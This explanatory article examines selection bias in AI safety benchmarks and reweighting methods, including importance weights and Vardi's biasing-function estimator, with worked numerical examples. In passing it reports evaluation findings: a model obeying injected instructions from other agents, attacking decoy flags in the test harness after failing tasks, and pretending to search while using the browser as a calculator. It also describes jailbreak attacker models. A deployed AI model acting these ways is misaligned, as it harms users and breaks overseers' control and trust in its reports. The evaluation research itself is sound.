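# Can reweighting correct safety benchmarks built from chosen prompts? Selection bias and the estimation of deployment risk

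## What does a safety benchmark score say about harm in deployment?

A safety benchmark is a fixed set of prompts for testing whether a language model gives harmful responses. The model responds to each prompt, a grader (often a second language model) marks each response as acceptable or as a failure, and the score is the share of failures. Before releasing a model, AI companies run many such tests, and they publish the results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany a release.

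Most safety benchmarks consist of chosen prompts, which people wrote, picked for difficulty or found easy to collect, rather than drew at random from use. A failure rate of 5% on such a benchmark therefore doesn't imply that one response in twenty will be harmful once the public has the model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives both a failure rate on chosen prompts and a deployment forecast for GPT-5.6 Sol. On difficult conversations taken from real use, 5.2% of the model's responses broke OpenAI's policy on sexual content. For general ChatGPT traffic, OpenAI forecast a rate of 0.07% of conversation turns, more than seventy times lower. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the corresponding figures for harassment were 17.8% and about 0.056%, which differ by a factor of roughly 300.

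Part of the gap arises because most conversations don't involve sexual content or harassment, and part because OpenAI built the difficult set around cases that its existing models had handled badly. The traffic figures are forecasts, and OpenAI still called the method experimental in the GPT-5.5 card, though only an enormous error could close gaps this large. OpenAI states in both cards that error rates on the difficult set do not represent average traffic, and it repeats the warning in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

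This problem arises whenever a sample over-represents some part of a population. If statisticians know how the sample arose, they can often correct for it by weighting some observations more heavily than others. We need a few definitions to judge whether the same correction works for safety benchmarks, which is a harder question.

### Failure rates as averages

An evaluation set is the collection of prompts in a test. The deployment distribution is the distribution of prompts and contexts that a model meets in real use, where the context includes the developer's instructions and the earlier turns of the conversation. Write $x$ for one such input and $p(x)$ for its probability in deployment. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same input can lead to a safe response on one occasion and a harmful one on the next. The failure probability of an input is therefore an average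 over responses:

$$r(x) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, B(x, y)$$

Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model answers $x$ with response $y$, and $B(x,y)$ equals 1 if that response is a failure and 0 if not. Deployment risk is the average of these probabilities over the deployment distribution:

$$R = \sum_x p(x)\, r(x)$$

Both averages matter. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls $r(x)$ the elicitation probability and reports many queries for which it is below 1% but not zero. Some were jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's safety training, that seemed not to work until the researchers sampled many responses. In an experiment in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), the model Grok-3 produced 25 rewrites of harmful queries, and rewording changed the probability of harm even where the meaning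 stayed the same, so a precise estimate for one query is a poor guide to the probability for another.

An evaluation set has its own distribution, $q(x)$, and the expected benchmark score is the same average with $q$ in place of $p$. Selection bias is the difference between the two averages due to how the sample was selected.

Jones and colleagues separate this problem from that of scale. A model that fails once in a million responses will almost certainly pass a test of a thousand prompts, but it has about a 63% chance of failing at least once in a million independent responses. To isolate the effect of scale, they assume that $q$ and $p$ are equal and use a small sample to forecast the worst failures in a large one. Their forecasts of the highest failure probability among up to 90,000 queries were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. In these experiments, however,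 a language model generated both samples from the same instruction. The result is good evidence that one can extrapolate from a few queries to many of the same kind, but it doesn't show whether one can extrapolate to queries of a different kind.

### A worked example

Suppose that traffic consists of three types of prompt, and that a benchmark contains equal numbers of each. The figures are invented.

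| Type of prompt | Share of traffic | Failure rate | Contribution to deployment risk | Share of benchmark | Importance weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | 0.1% | 0.09% | one third | 2.7 |
| Borderline | 9% | 2% | 0.18% | one third | 0.27 |
| Dangerous | 1% | 20% | 0.20% | one third | 0.03 |

The contributions add up to a deployment risk of 0.47%. The benchmark score is the unweighted average of the three failure rates, 7.4%, which is nearly sixteen times as high. Increasing the benchmark to a million prompts, still in equal thirds, would make the score more precise but no closer to the deployment risk.

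The remedy is to multiply each result by an importance weight, the ratio of an item's probability in the target population to its probability in the sample:

$$w(x) = \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}, \qquad R = \sum_x q(x)\, w(x)\, r(x)$$

An ordinary prompt has a weight of 90% divided by one third, or 2.7. The weighted average is (2.7 × 0.1% + 0.27 × 2% + 0.03 × 20%) / 3 = 0.47%. The inverses of these weights give the relative chance that each possible prompt enters the sample, which statisticians call a biasing function. In the example, a dangerous prompt is ninety times as likely to enter the benchmark as an ordinary one.

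The sum is correct only if the benchmark's prompts of each type are representative of that type in traffic. Suppose the benchmark's makers kept the dangerous prompts that had worked best against earlier models, and the new model fails on 60% of them rather than 20%. The same three weights give 0.87%, almost double the true risk, because they correct the proportions of the types but not the selection of prompts within each type.

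Weighting also assumes covariate shift, meaning that the inputs follow different distributions in the sample and in the target, but the outcome for a given input follows the same one. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) traces this idea to Shimodaira (2000). *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift* (2025) treats estimating an average under this assumption as the core of the subject, and deployment risk is such an average. The assumption can fail even when a developer releases the same language model it tested, because the product may differ from the model alone. OpenAI runs its disallowed-content benchmarks without ChatGPT's system-level safeguards, some of which block unsafe responses before a user sees them. Weighting the prompts cannot correct for the effect of those safeguards.

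Weighting cannot correct for kinds of prompts that the benchmark leaves out entirely. It requires that the target distribution's support, the set of items it can produce, lie within the sample's. If the benchmark had no ordinary prompts at all, weighting could still give a failure rate of 3.8% for the borderline and dangerous tenth of traffic, but it could give no rate for the other nine tenths, where about a fifth of all failures occur. Thin coverage is a less severe problem, but it makes the estimate depend heavily on a few sampled items with very large weights. *Between Resolution Collapse and Variance Inflation* (2026), a paper on detecting anomalies, states the support condition for its own weights and trims the most extreme of them, which introduces some distortion.

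### Finding failures and counting them

The equal-thirds benchmark is still useful to someone who wants to repair the model, because it gives them far more failures to study. In 1,000 prompts drawn at random from the traffic above, a tester would expect about ten dangerous prompts and two failures among them, whereas 1,000 benchmark prompts would include 333 dangerous ones and produce about 67 failures.

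Software engineers have long distinguished these purposes. Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998), in *Evaluating testing methods by delivered reliability*, separated debug testing, which looks for defects so that engineers can remove them, from operational testing, which measures how reliable the program already is. Operational testing needs an operational profile, which *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025), a paper on autonomous vehicles, defines as a probability distribution over a system's inputs that represents how often each is expected in actual operation. For a language model, this is the deployment distribution. Operational testers must select inputs from the profile at random, whereas debug testers tend to ignore it. In practice the two kinds of testing overlap, and the 2025 paper cites research in which operational testing found more bugs than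 directed testing did.

*Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) applies the distinction to AI and places benchmarks of difficult tasks closer to debug testing. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) find that the tests AI companies run before a release mix both purposes. Developers want to know how a model responds in situations that almost never occur in traffic, and also which misbehaviours will occur and how often. Williams and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, consider traditional evaluations crucial for stress-testing but poorly suited to estimating frequencies.

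Selection bias is not a problem for stress-testing, because one harmful response proves that the model can produce it, however the tester found the prompt. The bias matters when someone uses the score to estimate how often the model fails. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) goes further and argues that the critical question for deployment is how often a failure occurs, not whether it can. That claim is too strong for the gravest harms. Jones and colleagues point out that a single failure can be catastrophic when the stakes are high, and give instructions for making chlorine gas as an example.

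Even when two models are tested on the same chosen prompts, the one with the better score can pose more risk in deployment. Suppose a new version of the model in the table fails on 10% of dangerous prompts instead of 20%, but on 0.3% of ordinary prompts instead of 0.1%. The benchmark score improves from 7.4% to 4.1%, but deployment risk rises from 0.47% to 0.55% because ordinary prompts are much more common in deployment.

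Better statistical analysis of the benchmark itself does not solve this problem. According to the news site ExecutiveGov, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is performance on a fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy is performance across a broader population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy covers more, but questions similar to those in a benchmark are still not the questions that users ask.

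### From a failure rate to a number of incidents

Forecasting incidents from a benchmark rate takes one multiplication, which Broadwater (2026) carries out in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*. The method (APST) is named after stress tests in reliability engineering, which use heat, vibration or excess voltage to bring out a component's faults sooner. Broadwater drew 90 prompts from AIR-BENCH 2024, a benchmark built on a list of risk categories, with five prompts for each of 18 categories such as fraud, privacy violations, and military and warfare. Each model answered every prompt 100 times at temperature zero, the setting meant to make its output vary least, and GPT-4o mini graded the resulting 9,000 responses per model.

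With only three responses per prompt, Google's Gemma 3N E4B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B had looked much alike, with safety scores of 0.978 and 0.989 out of 1. In the larger run they failed on 19.5% and 7.8% of responses. Broadwater multiplies the failure rate $\hat{p}_f$ by the expected number of queries $Q$:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{failures}] = Q \times \hat{p}_f$$

For 100,000 queries, this gives 19,504 expected failures for Gemma and 7,821 for GPT-OSS. The counts depend heavily on how failure is defined, as Broadwater also shows. They drop to 5,361 and 1,262 if only harmful responses count. Most of Gemma's 19,504 expected failures are responses labeled as lacking an explicit refusal. The grader had to apply this label when a response to a harmful request did not explicitly refuse, even if the response was safe.

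Broadwater states that the formula is a first-order approximation that treats responses as independent events under fixed conditions. It leaves out changes over time, users who adapt, failures that occur together and the memory of AI agents. Broadwater also says that the failure probabilities hold for "the evaluated operational profile" and are not a universal guarantee. Yet Broadwater presents the formula as an estimate of risk "under realistic deployment conditions", and the two descriptions are consistent only if real queries resemble the 90 prompts. The operational profile in this test is an even split among 18 kinds of risky request, a mix that no general-purpose assistant receives.

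Sampling a hundred responses to a prompt instead of three gives a much more precise estimate of $r(x)$ for that prompt, but it adds no new prompts. It also doesn't change the expected average over the same 90 prompts, so repetition alone cannot explain why the two models looked so much safer in the short test. Converted to that test's three-level scale, the larger run's results are about 0.88 for Gemma and 0.92 for GPT-OSS.

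Forecasting incidents requires an estimate of exposure, meaning how often users send such prompts. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann et al., 2026) recommends combining benchmark rates with estimates of prevalence in real use, and calling the raw rates observed frequencies rather than probabilities. This would greatly change Broadwater's counts. If one query in a hundred resembled the 90 prompts and neither model ever failed on the rest, we would expect about 195 failures per 100,000 queries for Gemma and 78 for GPT-OSS.

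That adjustment leaves the ratio between the models unchanged only because it assumes no failures on the other 99,000 queries. Most of GPT-OSS's failures were incoherent text, which might also appear in its answers to harmless questions. If it failed on 0.1% of those other queries, that would add 99 failures to its 78, and its advantage over Gemma would nearly disappear.

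## How are the prompts in safety evaluations chosen?

Reweighting a benchmark requires knowing how its prompts were selected. Few benchmarks use random sampling. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 17.1% used random sampling for at least some of their items and 7.0% used it alone.

The review began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and the model GPT-4o mini narrowed them to 522. Then 29 expert reviewers kept 445 and answered a standard set of questions about each. They sorted sampling methods into four kinds, and many benchmarks use more than one.

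| Sampling method | How authors get their items | Benchmarks using it | Benchmarks using it alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted | Define a space of tasks and pick from it strategically | 55.2% | 17.5% |
| Criterion | Filter a larger set by stated rules | 46.2% | 10.8% |
| Convenience | Take datasets that are readily accessible | 39.3% | 12.3% |
| Random | Define a space of tasks and draw from it at random | 17.1% | 7.0% |

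Bean and colleagues report that 12.3% of benchmarks relied entirely on convenience sampling and another 27.0% relied on it in part, which adds up to 39.3%. Their recommendations, however, give 27.0% as the share that used it at all. All of these percentages are rough. When two reviewers independently coded the same 46 papers, their answers on sampling method overlapped by only 37.8% on average, one of the lowest figures for any question. Even so, random sampling would be normal only if its true share were about three times the reported one.

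Benchmarks that use random sampling in this sense draw from a population their authors define, which may differ greatly from what users ask. One benchmark in this group sampled informal text from Semantic Scholar, a search engine for research papers, to test whether models could rewrite it as academic prose.

Of the benchmarks, 43.3% included items that their authors wrote by hand, 42.6% reused data from existing benchmarks, and 31.2% included items that a language model generated. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

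Only about 8% of these benchmarks concern alignment, and the review leaves out tests that companies publish outside the conferences. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 benchmarks specifically for safety, and they describe their counts as indicative trends. Of these, 170 (81%) test only for predefined, known risks, typically with fixed prompts. Another 33 are designed to find new instances of a risk that researchers already understand, and only two are designed to find behaviour that nobody had foreseen. In 68% of the benchmarks, each test is a single exchange, although users often hold long conversations.

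In 79% of the benchmarks, the main or only result is the proportion of responses that pass or fail. Deployment risk can still be estimated from such proportions, but they don't show how severe the failures are. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguish between levels of harm. Yu and colleagues also found that some authors present these proportions as probabilities of unsafe behaviour.

Almost all the benchmarks (94%) come with some acknowledgment of uncertainty, typically a disclaimer. Authors who try to reduce the uncertainty mostly try to make their graders and human annotators more reliable. They mention uncertainty about how a score relates to deployment risk only in disclaimers about scope.

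### Prompts written for a list of hazards

Prompts for safety evaluations come from six main sources. People write them to test for particular hazards, or a language model generates them. Developers reuse them from an older benchmark, or keep them because an earlier model failed on them. Evaluators can also take them from public chat datasets or sample them from a product's logs.

In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI describes a purpose-built test of whether an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with tools, will follow instructions from other agents that its user never asked it to contact. OpenAI gave the agent a browsing task and access to a simulated message board containing posts that urged it to disclose private information or approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions in 52% of samples and GPT-6 Astra in none. OpenAI says that it repeatedly revised the test to elicit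 the behaviour, but does not say how many times or which model it tried the revisions on. If it kept revising until Sol failed often, the 52% partly reflects how much it revised the test.

Scenarios like this can be far from anything users do. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024), from an industry consortium, acknowledges the criticism that some benchmarks have low ecological validity, meaning their tests do not closely resemble real-world data.

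The list of hazards also determines what a benchmark leaves out. In *AIR-BENCH 2024*, Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2024) grouped 314 risk categories from 8 government regulations and 16 company policies into 45 broader categories, then checked three earlier benchmarks against them. HarmBench covered 12 of the 45, HEx-PHI 23 and SALAD-Bench 32. None of the three covered automated decision-making, such as judging whether someone qualifies for a loan, so reweighting their results could not give a failure rate for those requests.

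Language models drafted most of AIR-BENCH, the benchmark from which Broadwater took 90 prompts. For each of the 314 categories, GPT-4o, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus proposed prompts, and human experts edited them, typically over two or three rounds, until they had five to ten good prompts. GPT-4o then wrote versions in uncommon dialects and versions that appealed to an authority, both meant to make safety-trained models more likely to comply. These versions make up about two thirds of the 5,694 prompts.

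Zeng and colleagues explain in detail what they wanted from a prompt, but in describing the drafting they do not say how many drafts the experts rejected. They also include a similar number of prompts in every category, regardless of how often people make that kind of request.

More recent sets use dedicated attacker models. For its static jailbreak evaluations of Astra, OpenAI instructed several of these, including one called GPT-Red, to get past the safety training of earlier GPT models. Half of the prompts in each evaluation came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate training data, so Astra is less likely to have simply learned to recognise the attacks. OpenAI reports 95% confidence intervals for the results. It doesn't report how many attacks the models attempted or how it chose the final set, and the intervals cannot reflect either.

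### Older tests and earlier failures

When a benchmark reuses prompts, its contents also depend on how those prompts were first selected. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators. Its setters choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a benchmark of old AIME questions would not predict how well a model handles larger numbers. According to Zeng and colleagues, the safety benchmark SALAD-Bench combines eight public benchmarks. Reconstructing how its prompts were chosen would require the selection procedure for each of the eight.

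Developers may then select again from a benchmark's tasks. ExploitGym is an academic benchmark of hacking exercises in which a model tries to capture a "flag" hidden in a target system. OpenAI took some of the hardest exercises and hid a second flag outside the target, in the software that runs the test, which a well-behaved model should not attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, mounted a substantial attack on these decoys in 55.4% of cases, whereas Astra never did. OpenAI says it picked difficult or impossible tasks to see whether a model would cheat after its legitimate attempts failed. It does not explain how it ranked the tasks by difficulty or what share of them it kept.

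OpenAI's Challenging Prompts evaluation sets consist of production prompts that had earlier induced misbehaviour. Selecting prompts this way can produce a very different mix from the traffic they came from. In the invented traffic from the earlier worked example, 90% of prompts are ordinary, 9% borderline and 1% dangerous. If a developer samples one response from the old model to every prompt and keeps the prompts that produced a failure, the resulting set is 19% ordinary, 38% borderline and 43% dangerous. Within each type, the set also overrepresents the prompts on which the old model was most likely to fail.

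This rule also makes models harder to compare. Each prompt is in the set because the old model, but not necessarily the new one, failed on it at least once. Some of the new model's apparent improvement may come from this difference alone. OpenAI makes a related point about its jailbreak evaluations, where it expected lower refusal rates from GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol because the attackers had been targeting earlier models. When the rate of a type of misbehaviour changed substantially after release, Challenging Prompts did little better than a coin toss at predicting the direction of the change.

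OpenAI introduced these sets because its models were scoring close to the maximum on the older ones, so the choice of prompts changes as models improve. The Astra card gives the selection principle but not the details needed to reconstruct the selection, such as which models' failures counted, when they occurred and how many conversations OpenAI searched to find them.

Some evaluations use prompts that users have selected. OpenAI tests factual accuracy on ChatGPT conversations that users had flagged as containing errors, and it warns that it expects much higher error rates on this set than in production. The set over-represents errors that users noticed and reported, so an obvious falsehood is more likely to be included than a convincing one, even though the convincing one may do more harm.

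### Prompts from real conversations

Public chat datasets contain prompts that people sent for their own purposes. Evaluators can filter these datasets for risky material or draw from them at random. Yu and colleagues recommend using real conversations, with tools such as WildTeaming, which searches for new variants of known attacks. Williams and colleagues drew 100,000 conversations at random from the WildChat dataset, without filtering for risky material.

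Even a random sample of WildChat is not a random sample of current use. WildChat's creators collected the conversations in 2023 and 2024 by offering free access to ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4) to people who agreed to the release of their anonymised chats. Williams and colleagues do not expect these chats to represent current use as well as recent logs do. They describe the terms of the offer but not how the people who accepted it differed from other ChatGPT users.

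Their main method, deployment simulation, uses OpenAI's logs. A new model responds to prefixes from an earlier model's traffic. A prefix is a conversation up to and including one of the user's messages. The researchers sample uniformly from all eligible user messages, so a conversation with twenty eligible messages is twenty times as likely to contribute as a conversation with one, which is appropriate for estimating a failure rate per response. Of the six routes, this one comes closest to having a known biasing function, at least among eligible messages.

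The ChatGPT experiments cover only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They exclude employees, business customers on ChatGPT Enterprise, Temporary Chats, traffic from the coding agent Codex, and all traffic through the API, the interface that other companies use to build products on the models. They also exclude conversations with file attachments because of technical limitations. Williams and colleagues say that their estimates best represent this filtered traffic, but they do not report what share of traffic each exclusion removes. For a separate experiment on coding by OpenAI staff, they sampled about 120,000 Codex sessions uniformly from those with the full state of the code available.

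### Why developers choose difficult prompts

The main argument for targeted selection is that it finds rare failures in fewer conversations. Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophic failure occurring once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million. The chance is about one in ten, and developers could learn little about the cause from a single example. OpenAI's decoy test, by contrast, produced an attack to study in more than half of its runs. Purpose-built tests can also cover abilities that a new model has but its predecessor lacked, which prompts from old traffic may never require.

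Developers often acknowledge these limits when they publish such results. OpenAI says its tests for users under 18 focus on difficult cases and rare risks, and that readers should not treat the results as estimates of how often the behaviours occur in typical use. It also warns against reading too much into Astra's perfect record on the decoys, because the test covers only two planted services in unusually hard exercises.

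Targeted selection is limited even for finding failures, because someone must first have thought of the failure or seen it. For example, GPT-5.1 used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search, a behaviour OpenAI calls calculator hacking. OpenAI was not yet tracking this behaviour when it released the model. Williams and colleagues later found that an automated audit of simulated ordinary traffic would have revealed it before release.

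## How does the biasing-function method correct a chosen sample?

The importance weights in the earlier worked example required the share of each type of prompt in traffic. Developers may know the rule by which prompts entered a sample without knowing how much traffic the rule excluded. The biasing-function method needs only the rule for each sample, and it estimates the shares from the samples.

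The biasing-function method goes back to the statistician Yehuda Vardi. Vardi (1985), in *Empirical Distributions in Selection Bias Models*, considered several samples from one unknown population, each drawn by a known rule but not necessarily at random. Vardi showed that the samples can be combined to estimate the population if they are suitably connected. The estimate is the distribution that makes the observed samples most probable, called the maximum likelihood estimate. Gill, Vardi and Wellner (1988), in *Large Sample Theory of Empirical Distributions in Biased Sampling Models*, then proved that the estimate converges to the true population as the samples grow, and that in large samples it is as precise as an estimate from such data can be.

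Laforgue and Clémençon (2019), in *On Statistical Learning from Biased Training Samples*, brought the method into machine learning and added error bounds for finite samples. The published version is Clémençon and Laforgue (2022), *Statistical learning from biased training samples*. To train a model, they compute a weighted average loss for many candidate models and pick the one with the lowest average. Estimating deployment risk is simpler because the model is fixed and the loss is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise.

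### The model

Let $z$ be an item, here a prompt together with the model's response, and let $P$ be the distribution of items in deployment. A developer has $K$ samples. Sample $k$ contains $n_k$ independent draws from its own distribution $P_k$, which is related to $P$ by

$$\frac{dP_k}{dP}(z) = \frac{\omega_k(z)}{\Omega_k}, \qquad \Omega_k = \mathbb{E}_P[\omega_k(Z)]$$

The left-hand side is an item's probability in the sample divided by its probability in deployment, which is the inverse of an importance weight. The biasing function $\omega_k(z)$ gives the relative chance that an item enters sample $k$. The normalising constant $\Omega_k$ is the average of $\omega_k$ over deployment, and dividing by it makes the sample's probabilities add up to one.

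In the simplest case, $\omega_k$ is 1 for items that a rule admits and 0 for all others, and $\Omega_k$ is the share of traffic that the rule admits. A biasing function can also take more than two values. Gill and Wellner, in an earlier report with the same title as the 1988 paper, give the example of length-biased sampling, in which an item's chance of selection is proportional to its length. Deployment simulation samples chat messages uniformly, so longer conversations are more likely to be selected. In this case, $\omega$ is the number of messages in a conversation, and $\Omega$ is the average of that number across conversations.

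The method assumes that the developer knows every $\omega_k$ but knows neither $P$ nor any $\Omega_k$. Clémençon and Laforgue stress that knowing the biasing functions provides no information about the target population. For example, a developer may know that a filter admitted only borderline and dangerous prompts without knowing whether such prompts make up a tenth of traffic or a thousandth. The developer needs to know each $\omega_k$ only up to a constant factor, since doubling $\omega_k$ doubles $\Omega_k$ and leaves their ratio unchanged. Whether developers can know even this much about prompts they wrote themselves is a separate question.

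When there is a single sample that could have included any item, each item gets a weight of $1/\omega$, and the weights are then scaled to add up to one. For the equal-thirds benchmark, this gives 0.47%, the same as the earlier importance weights. Vardi's equations solve the harder case of several samples whose rules each exclude part of the traffic.

### Combining two samples

In the same invented traffic, 90% of prompts are ordinary, with a failure rate of 0.1%, 9% are borderline, with a rate of 2%, and 1% are dangerous, with a rate of 20%. Suppose a filter labels each prompt correctly and two teams use it to build evaluation sets. One team discards the dangerous prompts and draws 1,000 at random from the rest (set 1). The other does the same after discarding the ordinary prompts instead (set 2). Neither team records how much it discarded.

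On average, set 1 will contain about 909 ordinary and 91 borderline prompts, and set 2 will contain 900 borderline and 100 dangerous ones. If the samples match these averages exactly, the failure rate in the pooled 2,000 prompts is 2.04%, more than four times the true risk of 0.47%.

Laforgue and Clémençon set out the correction as an algorithm, which starts from the pool. Write $\lambda_k = n_k/n$ for the share of the pool that comes from sample $k$, where $n$ is the total number of items. The pooled distribution $\bar{P}$ is a mixture of the $P_k$ in these proportions. Its density relative to deployment, written $m(z)$, is therefore

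$$m(z) = \frac{d\bar{P}}{dP}(z) = \lambda_1 \frac{\omega_1(z)}{\Omega_1} + \dots + \lambda_K \frac{\omega_K(z)}{\Omega_K}$$

In the example, both $\lambda_k$ are one half. The density is $\tfrac{1}{2\Omega_1}$ for an ordinary prompt, which only set 1 can include, and $\tfrac{1}{2\Omega_2}$ for a dangerous one, which only set 2 can include. For a borderline prompt it is the sum of the two. If no item has a density of zero, we can invert the relation and recover deployment from the pool:

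$$dP(z) = \frac{d\bar{P}(z)}{m(z)}$$

The developer can estimate $\bar{P}$ directly from the pooled sample and knows the $\lambda_k$ and $\omega_k$, so only the $\Omega_k$ are missing. Each $\Omega_k$ is itself an average over $P$. Substituting the formula for $P$ into that average, and using the pooled items $z_1, \dots, z_n$ in place of $\bar{P}$, gives one equation for each sample:

$$\hat\Omega_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\omega_k(z_i)}{\sum_{l=1}^{K} \lambda_l\, \omega_l(z_i) / \hat\Omega_l}, \qquad k = 1, \dots, K$$

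The equations are circular because the constants determine the weights, the weights determine the corrected traffic, and the corrected traffic determines the constants. The solution is the set of constants that the calculation returns unchanged. We can look for it by guessing the constants and repeating the calculation. If we start the example with $\hat\Omega_1 = \hat\Omega_2$, the ratio $\hat\Omega_1/\hat\Omega_2$ goes from 1 to 2.4, then to 3.6 and 4.6, and eventually settles at 9.9.

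The equations determine only this ratio, because multiplying all the constants by the same number does not affect them. Laforgue and Clémençon therefore set the last constant to 1 and solve for the other $K-1$. The number of unknowns depends on the number of samples, not the number of prompts.

In a case this small, we can also calculate the ratio $\Omega_1/\Omega_2$ directly. Borderline prompts make up one eleventh of set 1 and nine tenths of set 2. Both sets sample the same borderline traffic, so these shares must differ because the sets cover different amounts of other traffic. If $b$ is the unknown share of borderline prompts in deployment, then $b/\Omega_1 = 1/11$ and $b/\Omega_2 = 9/10$. Dividing the second equation by the first eliminates $b$ and gives $\Omega_1/\Omega_2 = 9.9$. This matches the true values, which are 0.99 and 0.10 because set 1 was drawn from 99% of traffic and set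 2 from 10%.

Given the constants, the algorithm computes a weight for each item and scales the weights to add up to one:

$$\pi_i = \frac{\left(\sum_l \lambda_l\, \omega_l(z_i)/\hat\Omega_l\right)^{-1}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(\sum_l \lambda_l\, \omega_l(z_j)/\hat\Omega_l\right)^{-1}}, \qquad \hat{R} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \pi_i\, B(z_i)$$

As before, $B$ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The weights in the table are scaled to average 1, so each corrected share is the pooled share times its weight.

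| Type of prompt | Set 1 | Set 2 | Share of pool | Weight | Corrected share | Failure rate | Contribution to risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 909 | 0 | 45.5% | 1.98 | 90% | 0.1% | 0.09% |
| Borderline | 91 | 900 | 49.5% | 0.18 | 9% | 2% | 0.18% |
| Dangerous | 0 | 100 | 5.0% | 0.20 | 1% | 20% | 0.20% |

The estimate is 0.47%, although neither team knew any of the traffic shares. Borderline prompts get a slightly lower weight than dangerous ones because they could enter the pool in two ways. A prompt's weight depends on its type, not on which set it came from, so a borderline prompt from set 1 counts as much as one from set 2.

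A developer could also draw a new evaluation set from the pool, using the $\pi_i$ as probabilities, instead of weighting the results. Laforgue and Clémençon suggest this for training, where it lets engineers keep their learning algorithm unchanged. In the example, the new set would be about 90% ordinary prompts, but many of them would be duplicates.

### Solving the equations as a minimisation

When two samples share one type of prompt, a line of algebra is enough to find the constants. Laforgue and Clémençon work through a case where two samples both contain positive and negative examples, in different proportions, which leads to a quadratic equation. With more samples, each constant appears in several equations, and solving them requires a computer.

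The problem is still well behaved, because solving the equations is the same as finding the lowest point of a convex function. Such a function curves upwards or is straight in every direction, so it has no false minimum in which a search could get stuck. Write $u_k = \log(\lambda_k/\hat\Omega_k)$ and define

$$D(u) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\left(\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{u_k}\, \omega_k(z_i)\right) - \sum_{k=1}^{K} \lambda_k u_k$$

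The logarithm of a sum of exponentials is a convex function, an average of convex functions is convex, and subtracting a linear term doesn't change that. At a minimum, the slope of $D$ in each direction is zero, which means that

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{e^{u_k}\, \omega_k(z_i)}{\sum_l e^{u_l}\, \omega_l(z_i)} = \lambda_k, \qquad k = 1, \dots, K$$

These are the equations for the normalising constants, slightly rearranged. If someone removed the labels that record which sample each item came from, the fraction would be the probability that item $i$ came from sample $k$. The equations require these probabilities, summed over all items, to equal the size of sample $k$. In the example, set 1 has 1,000 prompts and all 909 ordinary prompts must have come from it, so 91 of the 991 borderline prompts must have come from it too. The odds that any one borderline prompt came from set 2 are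 therefore 9.9 to 1, the same ratio as before.

Vardi solved the equations iteratively, updating the unknowns in turn. Clémençon, Laforgue and Vogel (2022), in *Fighting Selection Bias in Statistical Learning*, used stochastic gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks. It suits the problem because $D$ is an average over items, so a program can estimate its slope from a small batch at a time. They combined image datasets this way, taking 4,000 steps with batches of 100 images.

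### Sets with nothing in common

Suppose the team behind set 2 discards borderline prompts as well, so that its 1,000 prompts are all dangerous. The two sets together still cover every type of traffic. Set 1 has a failure rate of 0.27% and set 2 has a rate of 20%, and each rate is correct for the traffic its set represents. The developer needs to combine the two rates but can't tell from the data how to do so.

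Let $s$ be the unknown share of dangerous prompts in traffic. Whatever $s$ is, set 1 will contain ten ordinary prompts for every borderline one, and set 2 will contain nothing but dangerous prompts. Every value of $s$ between 0 and 1 therefore makes the observed samples equally probable, but each value implies a different deployment risk:

| Assumed share of dangerous prompts | Implied deployment risk |
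|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.29% |
| 1% (the true share) | 0.47% |
| 10% | 2.25% |
| 50% | 10.1% |

A million prompts in each set would not narrow this range. An evaluator who has a random sample of harmless traffic and a benchmark made up entirely of attacks has the same problem.

Vardi's condition for a unique estimate rules this case out. It uses a graph with a point for each sample and a line between two points if some part of the deployment distribution could have entered both samples. Formally, Laforgue and Clémençon connect samples $k$ and $l$ if $\mathbb{E}_P[\omega_k(Z)\,\omega_l(Z)]$ is at least some positive number $\kappa$. The graph must be connected, meaning that the lines form a path between any two points. In the original example, the expectation is 0.09, the share of borderline prompts. When set 2 contains only dangerous prompts, the expectation is zero, so the two samples are not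 connected.

Not every pair of samples has to overlap, as long as a chain of overlaps connects them all. In their slides for the paper, Laforgue and Clémençon give the example of a population of all ages. One sample covers ages 15 to 55, another 50 to 70, and a third everyone up to 20 and everyone from 60. People aged 50 to 55 connect the first two samples, and people aged 60 to 70 connect the second and third.

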